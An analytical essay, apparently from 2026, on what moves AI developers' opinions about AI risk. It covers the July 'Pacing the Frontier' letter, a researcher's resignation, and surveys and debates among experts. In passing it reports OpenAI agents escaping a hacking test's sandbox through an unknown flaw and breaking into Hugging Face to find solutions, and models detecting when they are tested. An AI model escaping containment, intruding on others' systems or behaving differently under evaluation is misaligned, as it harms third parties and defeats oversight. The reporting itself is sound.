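Hassabis is the only living public figure they name, and he appears twice. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, cites him as one of the prominent leaders who support being able to slow down. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, begins with "Hassabis was right". Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, cites his own company's position. Two or three comments are weak evidence, but they suggest that the public figures developers naturally quote are those who run labs.

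Pope Leo XIV wrote about AI in a 2026 encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, and Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah gave a speech at the Vatican. Olah had helped start Anthropic, a company devoted to AI safety, in 2021, four years before Leo became pope, so he shouldn't be counted as a convert. The Vatican gave him an audience that AI researchers don't normally reach, and his presence showed that at least one developer took the Church's interest seriously. None of this shows whether any developer changed a plan because of the encyclical, and none of the 70 commenters mentions it.

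Politicians seem to get their warnings from developers more often than the reverse. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's resignation in September, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that Congressman Ted Lieu tied the July letter to his proposed "kill-switch" bill. A worried engineer is a useful witness for politicians. Sanders might get a law passed, but engineers have less use for him as an authority on AI.

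Governments can also change what developers do without persuading them of anything. In 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of another (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter published on July 28, 2026, is the best evidence so far of what a large number of developers are willing to say in public. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop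 the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The open letter from frontier lab employees did not call for an immediate slowdown, so people who thought one premature could still sign. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, admired this restraint. He thought the drafters won support by asking only for preparations, writing "pace" instead of "pause", and not spelling out that AI might kill everyone.

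Soares went through the same text clause by clause and found it evasive. He objected to the framing "To realize AI's potential" because it presents AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, since a reader in Washington would think of AI models breaking into other companies' computers, while a signatory could privately mean human extinction. He would have preferred "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed that this was more honest but thought many signatories would have refused to sign a text with the word "stop" in it.

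By the end of the first day the letter had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The shares of staff below come from Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Trask counted the signatures again that evening and divided the count by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatories in the first list | Share of staff that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
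| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not calculated |
| Others | 18 | Not calculated |

LinkedIn's figure for OpenAI's staff may be too high, since the company reportedly planned to reach only 8,000 employees by the end of the year. With 8,000 employees, the share who signed would be 4.4%. Either way, Anthropic's employees were at least twice as likely to sign as OpenAI's. That could be because working at Anthropic makes people more worried, because worried people go to work there, or because its chief executive had signed.

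Many of the industry's most senior people signed too. They included Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Notebookcheck also lists Shane Legg and Sutskever, who now runs his own lab. An OpenAI researcher known on X as Roon appears under that pseudonym, though he said he signed with his real name and the organizers preferred the pseudonym.

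Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, whereas employees signed the letter against Google's Pentagon contract to oppose their own management. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's article argued that employees have power over their bosses but little over governments. By that standard, the letter's 1,134 signers addressed the wrong audience. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because they give officials cover to act.

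### What the signatories disagreed about

The comments range from mild prudence to terror. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive".

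They also disagreed about who should be in charge. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation now. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the lab Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. His colleague Luke Drago worried that many proposals for a pause would leave AI in the hands of a few people. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead, while an anonymous colleague wanted an effort that wasn't tied to any one country. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy and has many followers who want AI to advance faster, promised on X to fight a permanent pause.

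The signatories thus agreed on one request and little else. The headlines "1,134 AI workers fear extinction" and "1,134 AI workers want a slowdown" would each be wrong about some of them. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said they didn't want a pause.

### Why they signed

Many of the best-known signatories used the letter to state an opinion they already held. Victoria Krakovna of Google co-founded the institute behind the 2023 pause letter. Xerxes Dotiwalla, also of Google, wrote that he had dedicated his career to making AGI safe.

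Other signatories describe a recent change, and at least six of the commenters attribute their concern partly to progress they had seen firsthand. Matthew Rahtz, who had measured AI capabilities at Google for three years, called the recent pace "a shock". Alex Cloud of Anthropic was writing his own code a year earlier, but now tells Claude what he wants and lets it run the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude, wrote that the models do more of the work every month. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said progress was much faster than he had expected even a year before, and that he was "quite scared". These accounts resemble Hinton's and Bengio's. The argument that AI could speed up its own development is decades old, but these developers had begun to see it happen at work.

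The obvious alternative explanation is that a single incident frightened them. On July 21, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. According to The Decoder, they used a previously unknown flaw to get out, reached a machine with internet access and inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions. Nolan adds that Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

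Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Yet only one of the 70 commenters, Smith of Meta, mentions it. OpenAI's employees may have been reluctant to bring up their own company's embarrassment, but Anthropic's and Google's employees had less reason to avoid it.

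The dates also suggest that the break-in did not prompt the request. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on June 4, and Gizmodo reports that OpenAI soon called for an international body. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body on July 14. The break-in may still have brought in signatures and made executives more eager to endorse the letter. If the organizers kept a record of when each person signed, they could check whether signatures jumped after July 21.

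The number of signers may also have helped, since an engineer might hesitate to be the only person at her company to ask for a slowdown, but not to be one of hundreds. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped that coordination would become possible once people at all the labs, in China and the United States, could see that the others also wanted to slow down. Schulman, too, signed to help create this common knowledge.

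The list had 1,324 signatories by August 2, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and reports in September still put it at just over 1,300. About 86% of the August 2 signatories had signed by the end of the first day, which suggests that seeing the published names didn't persuade many others to sign. The organizers evidently gathered most of the names beforehand, a sensible strategy under Granovetter's threshold model, and potential signatories may have known who else was on the list. Anonymity presumably helped too. Some Anthropic employees signed anonymously even though their chief executive had signed, perhaps because they were concerned about future employers or strangers on the internet.

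Critics prefer a simpler explanation, that the letter suited the companies. The Next Web quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspect that established labs want rules that would keep out new competitors. When Amodei called for a slowdown again in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown is less of a threat to a leading company than to one trying to catch up.

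Company interest explains the letter's wording well, since the signatories asked the government to act and required nothing of their employers. But it doesn't explain why Meta employees signed. On the day that Meta's AI chief scientist and dozens of his colleagues did so, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Those employees gained nothing obvious by contradicting him. Critics who say the companies could "just stop" also miss the signatories' point. A lab that sincerely wanted to slow down, but only if its rivals did too, would ask for an outside referee, and so would a lab that wanted to protect its lead.

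Watching AI speed up their own work most likely worried developers enough to sign, and the break-in probably added urgency. The organizers' careful wording and the executives' approval then turned that worry into many signatures. The comments are imperfect evidence for this because only about 6% of the first signatories wrote one, they wrote for the public, and people seldom remember where they first heard an idea. Famous outsiders could have influenced many signatories years ago without anyone mentioning it.

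### The resignation in September

Coxon, one of the signatories, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, six weeks after the letter. Stanciuc reports that he was leaving the industry. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected it would have to cut corners if the race continued. He also worried that models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they can detect when someone is testing them.

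Money is an unlikely motive. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still owned some in OpenAI. The break-in seems to have affected his hopes as much as his fears. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, translates his thread, in which he said that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more feasible. He may therefore have resigned partly because he thought developers were ready to listen.

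Coxon gave some researchers at Anthropic an occasion to speak, much as the Vatican gave one to Olah, although they seem to have agreed with him already. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a research leader at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, backed much of what Coxon had said and added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hubinger had also signed the July letter. Coxon had urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or demand different conditions, but no wave of resignations followed.

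Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. In July he had asked only for the means to do this. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he said he was convinced by AI's increasing ability to build better AI and by the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Mint also reports that he told CNN he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but he didn't list Coxon as a reason.

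Amodei would have found it awkward to say that a 27-year-old who had just quit had changed company policy, so his silence on this point proves little. But his essay included a detailed plan, which he is unlikely to have put together in four days. Coxon may have influenced the essay's timing more than its content. In a second essay that November, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that developers can change the odds. That reads like a response to Coxon's use of the word "gambling".

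Altman agreed in public that the companies needed to pace frontier AI development. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says this had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI "in recent weeks", which suggests the discussions began before Coxon left. But Nolan reports that on August 28, a month after the letter, OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

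Amodei did commit Anthropic to one step regardless of what its rivals did. It would give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like the access employees have. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), notes that Altman soon promised to let evaluators in too. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had this access, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in November. A company gives up some secrecy when it lets evaluators in, so doing this is better evidence of conviction than a signature, but the evaluators have no power to stop a training run.

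## What moves AI researchers' opinions when it is measured?

Developers who signed the July 2026 letter often said that watching AI speed up their own work had alarmed them. But people's accounts of how they changed their minds are unreliable. A few researchers have therefore asked AI experts for their opinions before and after showing them an argument, to avoid relying on memory. Many more have polled experts only once, and their polls show how much the answers can depend on the way a question is asked.

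### Four texts and a talk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. One statement was "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They then read a short passage and rated the statements again. Software assigned each person one of four passages at random:

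- Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, on the fear that machines will pursue goals their makers didn't intend.
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a famous warning that deals mostly with other technologies.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid forecast of the near future.
- A WIRED news article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which doesn't mention AGI or existential risk and served as the comparison.

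After reading, people were slightly less inclined to call the risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. They were also similar for all four texts, including the news article, so they may have come from something other than the arguments, such as answering the same questions twice in one sitting.

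The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If the change in people's answers has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, two groups of 22 would have to differ by nearly 0.7 points for the study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A text that moved one reader in five by one point would change the average by only 0.2 points, and Field would most likely have missed it. A single short text probably doesn't have a large effect on experts, but it could have a small one.

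Readers rated Russell's passage the most convincing, but it didn't measurably change more minds than the others. Liking a text is different from changing one's mind, and people had already argued about this in 2022, when Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 researchers who had written machine-learning conference papers to rate several introductions to AI risk. They preferred technical texts by other machine-learning researchers. Their favorite was a series of blog posts by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and they disliked the more philosophical essays that effective altruists admired.

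Critics replied that Gates and Burns had asked how much people liked, agreed with and learned from each text, but not whether it had changed their minds. Steinhardt's series barely mentions existential risk, so it may have done well because it gave readers little to object to. Another critic suggested swapping the authors' names to see how much readers' preferences depended on the writer's status rather than the writing. Gates thought status probably did matter, although Gates, who is not an AI researcher, had given a talk that ranked near the top.

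A newer study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), found a larger shift in a very different group, the audience at a Harvard event for Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Soares presented his case for 13 minutes, discussed it for 35 with Kestin, who raised objections, and then took questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

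| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and the speaker helped write the study. Some people may also have raised their answers because the speaker they had just heard wanted them to. The 20% of experts who moved down were two people, far too few to show that the talk backfired. But the pattern among the rest makes sense if an argument works mainly on people who haven't heard it, and most staff at OpenAI or Anthropic have presumably heard this one.

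### Does learning the concepts make people worry?

Many of the experts in Field's survey were unfamiliar with much of the argument, or at least with its vocabulary. Field asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. The alignment problem is how to make AI systems pursue human values and interests. Scalable oversight means supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's point that almost any goal would give a machine reasons to stay switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

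| Concept | Know it well or know a fair amount | Never heard of it or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Field's detailed results show that 21% knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, but the abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it. The share who had heard of it was at least 37%, and probably higher, because the remaining 63% combines two answers, never having heard of it and having only heard of it. Some were also unfamiliar with technical terms outside AI safety. About 41% had never heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning, or had only heard of them.

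The experts' opinions also tended to cluster. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that the risks were overstated and that we could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The opposite view, AI as an "uncontrollable agent", is that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. These clusters don't divide the experts into two camps. Since 43% called the risks overstated and 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

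People who knew the safety concepts leaned towards the "agent" view. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. If so, teaching the research would be a simple remedy.

But people's opinions could also affect what they learn. Those who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and those who find the first article silly seldom go on to learn the terminology. A third possibility is that a few unusual respondents created much of the link between knowledge and worry. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, who know the concepts and worry about the risks, and most of them came from a fellowship program that also funded the survey.

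In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 10 are safety researchers who all know a concept and all deny that the risks are overstated. Of the other 90, 10 know the concept and 80 don't, and half of each group think the risks are overstated. Knowing the concept makes no difference to anyone's opinion in this example, but only 5 of the 20 people who know it (25%) think the risks are overstated, compared with 40 of the 80 who don't know it (50%).

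Only Field's random assignment of readings could show whether learning about the risks causes concern, and it found no clear effect. But a short passage is a weak substitute for a course, so Field's explanation could still be right. The Harvard audience gives it little support, because before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who didn't.

### How the question changes the answer

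*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and asked each of them one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| How likely is it that... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
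| human inability to control future advanced AI will cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. People could also use it to design a weapon, for instance. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, but the median answer for it was twice as high. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

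The wording mattered even more when Grace and colleagues asked about timing. They asked some researchers how many years it would be until there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the average answer was 17. Others estimated the probability for fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. The forecast year for a 50% chance also moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks.

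Some of these differences may be reasonable, because questions that sound alike can have different right answers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. You might say one in six if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, counting only the star you know about, but four in six if asked whether a star could come up. Someone estimating P(doom) could similarly count only the dangers she is sure exist, or also those she can't rule out.

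In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

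The two surveys may be compatible, even though between 41% and 51% of the researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' extinction questions put the chance at 10% or more. The London question asked only for people's biggest worry, so it can't show how many ranked extinction second. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction and a 95% chance that AI will flood elections with lies may well name the lies as her biggest worry.

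The 3.4% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she did most of the sorting by hand and that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Another 4% worried about alignment and control. Smaller categories covered advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment, with answers such as "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety". Combining these four categories with extinction gives at most 12%, which would rank above malicious use. But combining the various kinds of misuse gives nearly 25%, so extinction would still not be the leading worry.

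Each team's questions suited its own outlook. AI Impacts, the group behind Grace's survey, has received money from organizations that promote effective altruism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because many of the questions took a "doomer" perspective. Grace replied that it matters whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. O'Donovan and colleagues wanted to correct what they saw as an excessive focus on speculative risks. Only 15% of the people Grace's team contacted and under 8% of those O'Donovan's team invited replied, so strong feelings about the subject may have affected who took part.

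### What changed between 2022 and 2023

A question's wording matters less when surveys repeat it, because any bias should affect each round in much the same way. Grace and her colleagues ran similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2016, researchers saw a 50% chance of AI doing every task better than people by 2061. That date barely changed in the 2022 survey, moving to 2060, but moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

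Researchers' estimates of the danger did not rise with it. The median answers to the two extinction questions asked in both 2022 and 2023 stayed at 5% and 10%. On a broader question about long-run outcomes, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction fell from 48% to 38%.

In the months between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and warnings about AI became very prominent with the letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction. Yet the typical researcher came to expect powerful AI sooner but did not come to see it as more dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were apparently unusual in becoming more worried about the danger when they revised their timelines.

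The two surveys didn't follow the same individuals, so the warnings may still have persuaded some people while others grew more optimistic. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, though researchers from the original two answered much like the rest. Its results may also be out of date after three years, since someone who said 5% in 2023 hadn't yet watched a model do most of her programming.

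### Months of debate

Months of debate, like reading a passage or living through a year of headlines, may do little to change people's minds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, held a tournament for 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), the AI experts gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially moved the other after four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

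Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think, especially about a distant future, where they won't soon be proved wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested another explanation, that many participants hadn't encountered the arguments about AI before and had a dozen other questions to answer.

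The institute tested that possibility in 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

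Even those small changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their risk estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, but would lower it to 6.2% if a certain event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. If she thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening, the weighted average of her two possible future estimates is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, or 25%. This matches her current estimate, so she is being consistent while also saying in advance what would change her mind.

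One of the questions most likely to narrow the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most valuable mental work by 2100, but the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The two groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

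The sceptics said that theoretical arguments hadn't persuaded them but that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would. The escape of agents from OpenAI's test in July 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would have changed their minds by 2030. They may defer to their peers, or they may assume that people whose judgment they trust would change their minds only for a good reason. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. Either way, persuading colleagues a person respects may do more to change her mind than giving her another essay.

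Opponents in other fields seem to change their minds more often. Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had worked with their critics on joint studies, for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and most of the others said it was complicated. These scholars could run an experiment and look at the result, whereas the forecasters mostly had to argue about events decades away. The institute had also chosen its participants because they disagreed strongly, and undecided people might have changed their views more.

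### What the two sides disagree about

If sceptics of existential risk from AI cared less than others about human survival, evidence could not resolve the disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for its source in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technology executives. They used several AI models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. The models then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different guest to identify the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the others were settled.

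Guests mention some kinds of premise more often than others, so Koçak and colleagues also calculated how often each kind would cause a disagreement if every premise were equally contentious.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

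The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are a typical example. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop defenses, as they have against earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks a system that keeps modifying itself can't be controlled forever, and that a single failure could cause human extinction.

The optimists think AI will have only the drives its engineers give it, while the pessimists think it can develop goals and abilities that nobody intended. Field draws a similar contrast between a tool and an agent. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that their two groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction. The three teams used very different methods, so this division between optimists and pessimists is probably real.

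The podcast analysis also has weaknesses. It covers the reasons guests gave in public, which may not be their real reasons. About three-quarters of the arguments had at least one unstated premise that the AI models had to fill in, and human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers. Values could also influence people's claims about causes. If Jan Kulveit is right that builders favor ideas that let them feel good about their work, an engineer might believe that AI can be controlled partly because she wants to keep her job. Koçak and colleagues would then find no disagreement about values in her argument, even though her values had influenced it.

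Telling developers that extinction would be terrible probably won't change their views much, because they already agree. An experiment that tests whether models develop goals nobody gave them would address what they dispute.

### Do these results apply inside frontier companies?

Hardly any of the people in these studies are known to work at a frontier company. At most 18 of Field's respondents worked in industry. In the London survey, 77% worked at universities or research organizations, and the rest included government employees. Both surveys put a data scientist at a bank in the same category as a researcher at OpenAI. These two surveys and the one by Grace and colleagues also found people mainly through published papers, so they would have missed engineers who train secret models and publish nothing.

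Within these limits, researchers in industry don't look very different from academics. Karanam reports that similar shares of both named existential risk as their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI, and more likely to worry about hype themselves (7% compared with 4%). The frontier staff in Jasmine Sun's informal interviews sounded gloomier than the researchers in these studies.

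Wording very likely affects frontier staff's answers too, since it affected those of conference authors with plenty of mathematical training. Frontier staff probably also resist changing their minds, at least in response to arguments they have heard many times. But they see new models before anyone else does, which matters if demonstrations change opinions more than theory does, as the cases of the sceptical forecasters and the July signatories both suggest.

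A frontier company could test the effect of arguments much better than any outsider has. Anthropic has been hiring thousands of people a year. It could randomly choose 500 recruits to attend a debate about AI risk in their first month and another 500 in their third, and survey all 1,000 anonymously in their second. On the same assumptions as before, this experiment could detect a difference as small as about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with nearly 0.7 in Field's experiment.

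## How does an idea about AI change as it is retold?

The researchers in Field's experiment read original writing by Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, but developers often encounter an idea about AI after several retellings, perhaps from a colleague who saw a thread about a podcast that discussed a book. Each person who retells the idea drops some of it and reconstructs the rest.

### Messages passed along a chain

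The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people retell stories in a chain and described the results in *Remembering* (1932). One person read a story and wrote it down from memory, then the next read that version and did the same. The best-known story was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale in which two young men out hunting seals meet a canoe full of warriors. As Bartlett's British participants retold it, the story got shorter, canoes became boats and seal hunting became fishing. *Bartlett (1932), stories*, part of the manual for Dallinger, a program that runs such experiments, describes the general result that memories take on features of the rememberer's own culture.

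A message loses more when people pass it on to each other than when one person recalls it repeatedly. *Bartlett revisited* tested this with lists of words related to a word that was not on the list, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" without "sleep". People who recalled a list several times remembered about as many of its words each time, but the number fell markedly when they passed it from person to person. In both conditions, people wrongly recalled the missing word at a steady rate, so it made up a growing share of what people in the chains passed on.

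Bartlett's own work has also been distorted in retelling. Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, complain that psychologists credit him with the view that memory is never accurate, although he gave several examples of impressively accurate recall. *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* (2022) tested one implication of his theory. Over five retellings, people preserved the legend of the vanishing hitchhiker better than "The War of the Ghosts", presumably because they already knew how such stories go. They also did better when they expected a strict audience. So a warning about AI that resembles a familiar film should survive retelling fairly well, while an unfamiliar argument may come to resemble the film.

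*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) examined how people retell information about a disputed danger, which is closer to the way people talk about AI. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six press articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then discussed it freely with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations, and separately marked each sentence as reassuring, alarming or neutral.

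In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. People along the way added seven more, two of which survived to the end. The chains also diverged in topic, with one ending up on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding.

| | Start of the chain | Tenth position |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of one chain's information that was missing from another's | 53% | 87% |
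| Reassuring statements, compared with the start | 100% | about 11% |
| Alarming statements, compared with the start | 100% | about 24% |

The last two rows come from curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their counts. Speakers who thought such chemicals dangerous tended to leave out the reassurances, while other speakers tended to leave out the warnings. Listeners' opinions then shifted towards the tone of what they had heard, so opinions spread better than the facts behind them. In computer simulations of this process, a neutral message passed among like-minded people became steadily more extreme in the direction they already leaned. A message could even strengthen the view it had contradicted at the start.

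If AI developers behave in the same way, one balanced essay could strengthen whatever worry or optimism a team already has. But the participants knew nothing about triclosan and had nothing to consult, whereas developers know a lot about AI and can follow a link to the original. Their knowledge may help more than the link, because in a later experiment of this kind, knowing the subject reduced the bias but seeing the original information again did not.

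Qualifications are especially easy to lose because everyone who retells an idea has to repeat them. Suppose four people in turn pass on a forecast, and each keeps the words "but we could be off by years" with probability 0.6. The words reach the end with probability 0.6^4, or about 13%. To give them an even chance of reaching the end, each person would have to keep them 84% of the time. A developer who hears the forecast through five separate chains like this has about a 50% chance of hearing the qualification at least once (1 − 0.87^5). A developer who never hears it may reasonably think that five people have confirmed the forecast without it.

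### About five words

*You Get About Five Words*, a post by the LessWrong writer Raemon that is well known in the rationalist community, argues that the more people you want to coordinate, the less you can expect all of them to take in.

| People to coordinate | What they can all take in |
|---|---|
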